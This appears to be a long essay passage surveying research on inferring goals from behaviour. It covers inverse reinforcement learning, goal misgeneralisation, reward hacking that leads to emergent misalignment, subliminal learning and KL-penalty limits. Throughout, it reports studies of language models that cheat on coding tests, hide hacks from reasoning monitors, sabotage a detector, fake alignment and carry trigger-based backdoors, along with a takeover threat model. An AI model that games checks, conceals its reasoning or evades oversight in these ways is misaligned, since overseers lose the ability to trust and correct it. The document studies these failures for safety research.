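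Potential shaping explains why such tiny errors can matter. Suppose a reward adds 1,000 for stepping onto the flowers and subtracts 1,000 for stepping off them at the next move. With a discount factor of 1, the two amounts cancel and the behaviour doesn't change. With a discount factor of 0.99, the subtraction counts for only 990, so crossing the flowers gains 10, as much as a whole delivery. Because the amounts can be arbitrarily large, even the smallest error in the discount factor can change the behaviour.

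Errors in the observed policy can be just as serious. No continuous model of choice, including Boltzmann rationality, guarantees that a small error in the policy leads to a small error in the reward. For example, a courier with $\beta = 1$ who takes the pavement 50.25% of the time prefers it by 0.01, while one who takes it 49.75% of the time prefers the flower bed by the same amount. Telling these couriers apart would take a very long record, but choosing the wrong route for either would hardly matter. If the couriers chose extremely unreliably, with $\beta = 0.001$, the same percentages would mean preferences of 10 in opposite directions.

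These are worst cases, and the reward with the two amounts of 1,000 is very strange. Skalse and Abate suggest that engineers might avoid the problem by excluding such rewards in advance, provided that they don't exclude the true one. Villin and colleagues similarly assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights of limited size, and that the temperature is known. If the expert falls short of the behaviour that the model predicts, their guarantee gets worse only in proportion to the shortfall. They measure the return that a robot loses by using the inferred reward, which is a less demanding test than ranking every policy correctly.

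Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that a wrong model of how people choose can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that improving the model reduces them. More accurate models are therefore worth developing, even though a small improvement comes with no general guarantee.

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people discount the future by the same factor at every step and are indifferent to risk. Research on human decisions suggests that people discount steeply at first and then more gradually, and that they often care about risk. Estimates of how much people discount also vary widely across studies, so an observer is unlikely to get a person's discounting exactly right.

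### Demonstrators who are still learning

People also change as they gain experience. If all five of the courier's crossings came in the first week, they were probably experiments, and averaging them with the later deliveries would be misleading.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner makes mistakes whose average cost per step falls towards zero. If $r_t$ is the true reward for the learner's action at step $t$ and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the reward for the best action, the total cost of the mistakes in a task with only one state is

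$$(r_{\text{best}} - r_1) + (r_{\text{best}} - r_2) + \dots + (r_{\text{best}} - r_T)$$

An observer can find this learner's best action by guessing that it is the last action taken. The total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the upper limit on the learner's own loss. But no method can reliably recover the sizes of the rewards. If a courier tries both routes and then always takes the pavement, an observer can infer that the pavement is better, but not whether the flower penalty is 3 or 300.

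The other kind of learner gradually discovers the true rewards but remains Boltzmann-rational, so it still chooses worse options some of the time. The observer can work out the differences between the rewards from how often the learner takes each action. A courier who keeps making occasional mistakes therefore reveals more about the rewards than one who learns to avoid them, if the observer knows how those mistakes arise.

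In tasks with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues recover the total value of each action, including later rewards. They don't recover the immediate rewards, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

### What people assume about one another

People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Anyone who saw the courier walk around the flowers 95 times would conclude that the courier wanted to avoid damaging them, not that the courier wanted to trample them and was very bad at choosing how to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they behave. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions include a view of which behaviour counts as reasonable and don't come from observation alone.

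This is a good reply to the claim that a machine can't learn human goals at all. Assuming only that people choose better options more often than worse ones rules out the courier with $\beta = -1$. If we also assume that walking takes effort and that couriers want to complete their deliveries, we can use the roadworks to test how reliably the courier chooses. The theorem shows that goals can't be learned from behaviour without assumptions, but it doesn't show how few are needed.

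Even so, one problem with these assumptions is that the engineers can't check them with the same data. They can ask people to judge each other's behaviour, but the answers vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The inferred goal may therefore depend on whom the engineers ask and how they put the question.

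A strong assumption can also make an observer confident in a wrong conclusion. An observer who assumes that people are roughly rational will mistake a systematic bias for a preference. If shoppers regularly pay more after seeing a high number, the observer will conclude that the number makes the goods more valuable to them. Recording more purchases will make the observer more confident without correcting the mistake.

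A machine could learn some of the assumptions instead. If engineers know what people want in one task, such as winning a game, they can model how people choose in that task and apply the model to others. They can also start with a model that assumes noisy rationality and adjust it to fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early attempt at this promising, but Skalse and Abate report that it ran into significant practical difficulties. Engineers also still have to assume either that people make the same kinds of mistake in the new task as in the old one, or that people are close to rational to begin with.

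The choice of assumptions matters even more when a machine can influence the people it learns from. Suppose it shows someone manipulative advertisements and the person buys the product. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the purchase could mean that the person is rational and now wants the product, or that the machine has overridden their behaviour without changing what they want. A machine that assumes the first explanation will count the purchase as a success and show more advertisements.

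## Can we tell what a trained system is pursuing?

An observer can only infer the human courier's goals from the courier's behaviour. Engineers who train a robot by trial and error can look up the reward they wrote, but that is not enough to know what the robot is pursuing, because the reward is part of the training program rather than the robot. During training, the reward only affects how much more or less likely each action becomes. Afterwards, the engineers discard the reward and keep the policy. The policy contains whatever led to well-rewarded actions during training, which may not include any representation of the reward.

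Suppose the robot trains in 1,000 gardens, and in every one the path ends at the customer's door. A robot that heads for the door and a robot that follows the path to its end take the same actions and get the same rewards, so the rewards can't favour either, however long training lasts. If both robots are then placed in a garden where the path ends at a shed and the door is round the side of the house, the path-following robot will skilfully carry the parcel to the shed. The reward is still correct, since it gives 10 for reaching the door.

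### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes this failure in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agents still dealt with the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The system acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. It differs from reward hacking, in which the reward itself encourages something the designers didn't want.

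The same thing happened in their other games. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening the chests. They trained with few keys and many chests, so picking up a key always helped them earn rewards. When there were many keys and few chests instead, they kept collecting keys they had no use for.

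Placing the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels made the CoinRun failure much less common. The courier example suggests why. If 2% of the gardens had a door that wasn't at the end of the path, a robot that only followed paths would miss a reward of 10 in those gardens, or 0.2 per delivery on average, and training could correct the behaviour. But engineers can add such exceptions only for coincidences they have noticed.

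*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes more examples, including one without any reward training. The researchers gave the language model Gopher a few example conversations in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a needless question before answering. In another experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained beside an expert that always did so. The agent learned to follow its partner, and it kept following when the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, even though this reduced its reward.

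### What a model learns when cheating pays

In language model training, the reward itself is often wrong. A program that checks code by running tests also rewards code that tricks the tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat this way.

They started with a pretrained model and taught it about possible cheats, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that mentioned them. They then applied RL on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat returns an object that tests as equal to anything it is compared with. Another ends the program with a success code before the tests run, and a third edits a settings file so that failed tests are reported as passed.

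The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its scores got worse on tests unrelated to passing code checks. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. In another test, it helped build a detector for reward hacking as a coding assistant on the researchers' own project, and it tried to sabotage the detector 12% of the time. Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent.

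When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment in other situations fell by 75% to 90%. The reward and the cheats were the same in both versions of the training. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions makes a model more likely to act as a dishonest assistant in general, and that permission mostly prevents this because the model is then doing as it was told. If so, engineers could know the reward exactly and record every action in training and still not know which kind of model they had produced.

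Anthropic's experiment doesn't show that ordinary training has this result, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and told the model about the cheats in advance. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). In one version, the models learned to cheat despite explicit instructions not to. The cheating was easy to reproduce, but the broader misalignment was much less consistent.

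Olmo-7B, one of their most misaligned models, gave misaligned responses 12.8% of the time, averaged over six tests. Nearly 11 of those 12.8 points came from a single test of whether it would frame a colleague, where its rate was 65%. In two of the four models, training on the invented documents increased misalignment before any RL. This hadn't happened in Anthropic's experiment.

Later experiments left out the documents. One team trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding tasks and let them discover the cheats on their own. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet the training barely changed either model's scores on tests of broader misalignment. Both models did become misaligned when the team fine-tuned them on bad examples.

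Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. But when there was no obvious grader to please, it appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage of research.

In different experiments, rewarding models for cheating has produced one that is broadly hostile, one with a set of coding tricks, and one that pursues high scores by harmful means. The experiments differ in the model used, the variety of cheats and what the model had learned beforehand, and nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) may help because it introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

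Researchers can also test for particular motives. OpenAI has designed a test for reward-seeking, which is the pursuit of whatever the model believes its grader rewards. The team trains the model on invented documents about the grader's preferences, such as a preferred way of writing loops in code. If the model switches to that style, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users like the style, or just be repeating something it has read about many times. The test therefore pairs the grader's supposed preference with a conflicting one from another authority, so that the model has to choose between them. Other researchers found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's rate of cheating depended on what it believed about oversight and about the grader's ability, which is hard to explain if cheating is only a crude habit.

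### When training changes the explanation

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and when a model writes "let's cheat", engineers have much less to infer about what it is pursuing. But training can change what a model writes about its actions without improving the actions.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty by not mentioning the shortcuts. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of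 hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If there were 100 hacks at the start, and the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of their number, the model mentioned about 89 and left out 11. By the end there were 126, of which it mentioned 80 and left out 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model cheated more. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and no production model came from it, so the percentages may not carry over to other models.

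Google doesn't deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and it gives this run as an example of why. Avoiding such penalties may not be enough, because Golechha and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its base policy, could have a similar effect. With the penalty, their 32-billion-parameter model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. One possible reason is that the base policy would rarely write out a plan to cheat, so the penalty is larger for a long, frank plan than for the few words of code that do the cheating.

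It can also take a long time to discover how well a model can control its written reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored all current models on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

### Bad code and bad character

Engineers can read all the data a model is trained to imitate, but Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that this isn't enough to predict its behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI.

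They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some of these answers, it recommended that AI enslave humans. Its rate of misaligned answers was lower on a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, so 20% isn't an estimate of how it behaves in general.

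Their most informative control kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned. The code was identical, so the difference must come from what the examples imply about an assistant that writes it. An assistant that slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, and a model that becomes more like that assistant will also answer other questions maliciously. Telling a model that it may cheat during RL probably works for the same reason.

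This explanation resembles IRL, because fine-tuning seems to adjust the model towards a character that would explain the examples. But no engineer chose that character, and it isn't written down anywhere. The effect can also be hard to find by testing. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers with the trigger and almost never without it, so engineers who didn't know the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong.

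*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, looked for this character inside the network. The researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such training and found patterns that had become more active. One pattern corresponded to morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening that pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored good behaviour.

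The effect also appears without flawed code. In a later experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. It then cheated successfully 78% of the time on tasks where cheating did serious harm, up from 28%. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so this required less generalisation than going from flawed code to ruling the world.

### Traits that the data don't show

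A careful reader could see that something was wrong with the insecure code, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where the examples show no sign of a problem. They named it subliminal learning, in the paper of that title. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded any answer that wasn't made up only of numbers in the right format. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

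They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open questions, while students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, so the numbers can't contain a message about owls that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that explains why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start from the parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training add a small change $\Delta$. For any input $x$, let $J$ be the table that shows how each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small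 step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

$$\eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, take its product with $\Delta$:

$$\Delta^\top (\eta\, J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Copying the teacher's numbers changes some of the same parameters that gave the teacher its preference for owls. A student with a different starting point has a different $J$, so the two factors no longer combine into a square and the result could have either sign. The proof covers only one small step, while the experiments used many steps and trained on sampled text, not the teacher's exact outputs. The proof helps explain the experiments but doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

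In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced most of the effect to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. When they excluded those tokens from training, the preference mostly failed to transfer. Rewording the prompts was also usually enough to suppress the transfer. Engineers may be able to prevent it by paraphrasing the data or using a teacher from another model family, but reading the data more carefully is unlikely to help. This matters for companies that train new models on the output of older ones, at least if the models share an ancestor.

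### Inferring a model's reward from its outputs

If neither the written reward nor the training data shows what a system is pursuing, engineers could treat the system as the demonstrator and apply IRL to it. Unlike observers of a human, they can question a model as often as they like. They can also run an experiment in which they train it on a known reward and compare IRL's answer with that reward.

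Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small language models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model by RL to write less toxic text, using a known reward, then looked for a reward function that scored the trained model's non-toxic outputs higher than toxic outputs from before the training. The function was a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of a text. The method penalised scoring a toxic text higher twice as heavily as it rewarded scoring a non-toxic text higher.

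The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. RL with the original reward cut the smaller model's probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and RL with the recovered reward cut it to 6.2%.

These accuracies are weaker evidence about the models than they appear. RL had reduced the larger model's probability of toxic output only from 23.7% to 22.2%, yet the reward recovered from that model was the more accurate of the two. The researchers had arranged the comparison so that the preferred text was non-toxic and the other was toxic, so a function that separates toxic from non-toxic text would do well even if training had hardly changed the model's behaviour.

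Their method also produced a different reward function after each of 60 rounds of training. For the smaller model, eight of these functions classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some mainly punished toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because it reflects the variety of human preferences. That may help someone choosing a reward for a new model. But this model was trained on a single reward, so we can't tell from the variety which of the eight, if any, describes it.

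Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to narrow the choice. Their failure-aware method picks out pairs of texts that the current reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and trains a second set of weights on only these pairs, under stricter requirements. For each of several models, they used 20,000 pairs, each with one completion from before detoxification training and one from after. The failure-aware reward was right on about 82.5% of 10,000 test comments, against 77.0% for standard IRL. Models trained with the failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for the standard recovered reward and 4% for the true one.

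They also measured how far each recovered reward was from the true one, after removing differences of scale and average level. This measure differs from accuracy. Suppose the true rewards of four texts are 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the recovered rewards are 1, 4, −4 and −1. Both functions put the same two texts above zero, so the recovered one classifies all four correctly. Dividing each list by the sum of its absolute values gives 0.33, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.33 for the true rewards and 0.1, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.1 for the recovered ones. The absolute differences between the two lists add up to 0.93, on a scale where identical functions score 0 and opposite ones score 2.

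The same thing happened in the experiment:

| Method | Classification score (F1, higher is better) | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL (maximum entropy) | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, finding failures by itself | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Failure-aware, given the true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

In Patel and colleagues' own figures, the version that classified best was further from the true reward than standard IRL was, although they write that it recovered the reward most faithfully. The version that came closest to the true reward needed labels showing which texts were toxic, and engineers trying to discover an unknown goal wouldn't have such labels.

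### From a description to an internal goal

Even a perfectly recovered reward would only describe the system's outputs, and an observer can describe almost anything as having a goal. A thermostat, for example, behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees, whether or not it contains any such desire. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They prove that there is always some goal, together with beliefs about the environment, under which those responses give the best chance of success. This description may be trivial, for instance if the system supposedly believes that success is equally likely whatever it does. Usually several descriptions fit the same responses.

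An IRL learner that watched the CoinRun agent only on the training levels could explain every move by a reward for the coin. A reward for reaching the end of the level would explain the moves equally well, because the coin was always there. Many rewards fit the human courier's behaviour too, but these two lead to opposite predictions once somebody moves the coin. To choose between them, engineers need to observe the agent in new situations or find evidence inside the network.

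People who watch a learning agent face the same difficulty. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed nine people videos of a simulated agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes. Some concluded that it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward contained nothing about safety. In the standard version of this game, falling into a hole ends the run, so an agent rewarded only for reaching the exit also learns to avoid holes. If falling in were a short cut to the exit, this agent would learn to jump in, while an agent that was also pursuing safety would still keep away.

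In a second study, by Hilpert and colleagues, 34 people watched a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm learn their tasks. Their estimates of progress roughly followed the robots' actual improvement. They also credited the robots with goals and knowledge, and sometimes with reasoning, such as working out where the furniture was because they had broken it. The participants had been told each robot's task and reward beforehand, so it isn't surprising that many named the right goals. The interviewers in the first study had asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which probably encouraged human-like explanations. Still, the studies suggest that people can judge fairly well whether a robot is improving while being wrong about what it is improving at.

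Evidence from inside a network is harder to get, but it can support stronger conclusions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner. The researchers found 11 channels, groups of numbers inside the network, that tracked the cheese's position. When they altered these channels to indicate another place, the agent often went there instead. This is better evidence of an internal goal than a fitted reward is, because changing the supposed goal changed the behaviour. But the researchers could only partly control the agent, and it pursued different goals in different situations, so a single reward function would have described it poorly. The network was also tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers already knew to look for channels that tracked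 the cheese.

Nobody has found anything so specific for the long-term aims of a large language model, if it has any. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, doubted that recent incidents came from models with hidden long-term plans. He thought that current models mostly seek rewards or try to please graders, but warned that a model with a real long-term goal could behave exactly like one that was only cheating on a test, and that this would matter more as companies train models on longer tasks. Anthropic accepts that it is still hard to reliably find a model's most worrying behaviours before release. In CoinRun, researchers could safely find out what the agent was pursuing by moving the coin. The equivalent test of whether a model wants power would be to give it some, which is risky. Engineers have to use simulations instead, and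 a capable model may recognise those as tests.

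## Does later reward training preserve what imitation taught?

Engineers may not know what goals a model has, but they can try to keep reward training from moving it far from a policy they trust. For language models, that is usually the policy learned by imitation, because it writes roughly as people do. The standard tool is a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from that policy's. If the penalty works, reward training can make the model more useful while preserving most of the ordinary restraint it copied from people.

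### How the penalty changes the base policy

Let $B$ be the base policy, $r(x)$ the reward for an outcome $x$, such as a route or a whole answer, and $\lambda$ the price of each unit of divergence. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, B)$$

With $Z$ for the sum of $B(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$ over all outcomes, some algebra turns this into

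$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, B(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

Only the last term of $J$ depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Ideal training therefore multiplies the base probability of each outcome by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The cloned courier robot crosses the flower bed in 5% of deliveries, or odds of 1 to 19. The written reward is 2 higher for crossing than for taking the pavement, so training multiplies those odds by $e^{2/\lambda}$.

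| $\lambda$ | Deliveries across the flower bed | Expected return | Divergence from the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 5% | 6.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | 6.56 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 7.48 | 1.66 |
| 0.25 | 99% | 7.99 | 2.94 |

The penalty protects the courier's habit only while $\lambda$ is large compared with what the robot gains by breaking it.

Under this formula, if the base policy gives an action a probability of exactly zero, no reward can make the trained policy take it. The protection is much weaker for actions that are merely improbable, because the penalty grows only logarithmically as the base probability falls. Always taking an action that the base policy gives a probability of one in a million produces 13.8 units of divergence, and one in a trillion produces only twice as much. At $\lambda = 0.25$, an extra reward of about 3.5 is enough to outweigh the penalty for the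 one-in-a-million action. The engineers are therefore relying on the base policy to give extremely low probabilities to everything that a decent person would never do.

### Why a careful imitator can't rule much out

Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good imitator will not give such low probabilities. They study what happens when the base policy is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person.

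Part of the trouble is that divergence depends on direction. Imitation training keeps the divergence from the person to the imitator small, but this doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the trained policy to the person, which is what the engineers need. Suppose the human courier never crosses the neighbour's lawn, while the clone crosses it once in 100 deliveries. The divergence from the human to the clone is only 0.01. If reward training then leaves the clone unchanged, the robot's divergence from its base policy is zero, but its divergence from the human is infinite.

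A more serious problem appears in situations that the record doesn't cover. The paper's idealised imitator considers every program for computing a policy. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits.

Suppose the courier has never worked in snow, and we add an instruction to a program that predicts the courier well: if it is snowing, do whatever earns the most reward. Both programs make identical predictions for every recorded delivery, so the record gives no evidence for one over the other. If the addition takes $\Delta$ bits, the altered program still has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. The same addition works for every other program in the mixture, so the altered programs together have at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.

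That share is tiny, and a robot that sampled its actions from the imitator would almost certainly never act on it. But a robot in reward training gains by seeking it out. If the robot imitates the courier until the first snowfall and then does what the altered programs predict, its total divergence from the base policy after the snowfall is at most $\Delta \ln 2$, or about $0.69\Delta$, no matter how long it works.

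The paper's main theorem states this in general. For any event $E$ that has never happened before, and any target return $v$ below the best achievable, some policy exceeds the target after $E$ while staying within a divergence set by

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognises something. $U$ is the reward to maximise, which has a very short description if it is just a sum of incoming rewards. The number $v\,\xi$ is the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator's model gave to the history so far, and the added code uses it to decide when it has searched long enough for a good plan. The constant $d$ covers the rest of the code, including the search itself. (The published statement divides $\Delta$ by $\log 2$ where the proof supports multiplying, so it is true but looser than it needs to be.)

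Suppose the addition takes 1,000 bits, so the divergence is at most 693 nats. At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is then at most 693 units of reward. Crossing the flowers every time earns 1.9 more per delivery than the clone does, so the extra reward makes up for the penalty after about 365 deliveries in the snow.

The penalty eventually stops growing because the imitator updates on the robot's actions as if the human had chosen them. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, and here it helps the robot. The original programs gave each crossing a probability of 5%, so every time the robot crosses the flowers in the snow, the weight of the altered programs relative to the originals grows by a factor of 20. After a little over 230 crossings, the altered programs outweigh the originals, and the base policy itself predicts that the robot will keep crossing.

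The theorem shows only that the penalty allows such a policy, not that training will find it. The result is alarming if earning nearly maximal reward is dangerous. The four researchers think this is plausible for a very capable agent in the real world, since the surest way to keep earning the highest reward may be to take control of the reward and stop people from interfering. The courier's reward offers no such opportunity, so the worst outcome in that example is that the courier tramples many flowers.

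### Why more data help so little

The length of the record does not appear in the theorem. A longer record helps only because it already contains more of the events that are easy to describe, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe and $K(E)$ grows. Once the record covers several winters, for example, the courier is no longer unpredictable in snow, and the next unprecedented event has to be something else.

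The researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof counts the arrival of each time step as a new event and uses the fact that some very large numbers have very short descriptions. For example, $10^{100}$ takes hardly any more code to write down than $10^{10}$, although a robot would reach that time step vastly later. However long the record is, some easily described event has yet to happen for the first time. A KL budget small enough to prevent nearly maximal reward can therefore grow only just as slowly.

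The paper compares this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The parallel is fair but incomplete, because novelty alone isn't the danger. On a strange road, a car's imitator might predict that people slow down, and this would probably be right. The proof needs the imitator to keep treating it as a serious possibility that the person will suddenly behave like a perfect reward maximiser. Such behaviour is simple to describe, but no real courier acts that way in snow.

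Other measures of distance do worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 would let the robot do something in one delivery out of 10 that the human never does. The paper proves that under such a limit, the only actions that can become more likely are those that maximise expected reward, even if the base policy copies the trusted person perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out actions that the base policy would never take, so the researchers criticise the base policy rather than the penalty.

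### The teacher who stopped talking

The ideal imitator in the proof can't run on any computer, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in a real system, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The model wrote a conversation between a teacher and a student, and they used RL to train only the teacher's side. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

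The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token, as companies do, but had trouble tuning it. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so large that the agent never learned anything. So they capped the teacher's total divergence over the whole conversation at either 10 or 20 units.

With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned 0.5 each time. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget at the start to establish this pattern. Once both were sending empty replies, the base model also predicted more of them, so the teacher could continue using almost no more of its budget. A budget of 10 was too small for the change of spacing, and the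 teacher only partly succeeded in keeping the student's replies empty.

If the base model gives a pattern of behaviour a probability $q$, always following that pattern produces a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$ from the base model. A limit of 10 therefore allows any pattern to which Mixtral gives a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the model that imitates them.

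They then doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same total budget, which halved the budget per token. Even so, the teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10, and more often with a budget of 20. Engineers who track the average divergence per token could therefore miss this kind of change, because a short burst of divergence at the beginning can alter everything that follows.

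GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the resulting conversations in pairs and chose the untrained model over the budget-10 teacher 85% of the time and over the budget-20 teacher 89%. Reward training made the teacher worse, even though the policy stayed within a fairly strict limit.

The experiment shows that a reward maximiser can find a simple behaviour, in this case silence, to which the base model gave some probability, and then continue it while using little of its budget. It doesn't show that reward maximisation is attractive because it is simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge this and add that neither the model nor the training was strong enough to test the full theory. They ran three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

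Mixtral may also have tolerated silence because language models often continue a repetitive pattern once it has begun, rather than out of careful open-mindedness. A better model of teachers might predict that one would speak up after the third blank line. In that case, some of the effect would disappear as models improve. The theorem gives a reason to think it wouldn't disappear completely, but the experiment doesn't settle this, because a conversation between a teacher and a student is hardly unprecedented.

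Still, the result fits a pattern in earlier work that the paper cites, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models on an imperfect reward and tracked a better one. As the models moved further from the base policy, the better reward first rose and then fell. A policy that had found a simple way to score well on the imperfect reward would produce this curve.

### A more cautious base policy

The proposed remedy is to use the imitator that asks for help as the base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading candidates assigns, so it never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, provided that the true human policy is among those candidates. A trained policy's divergence from this imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so a limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the human. The programs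 that maximise reward in snow can no longer make any action more likely, because adding a candidate can lower a minimum but never raise it.

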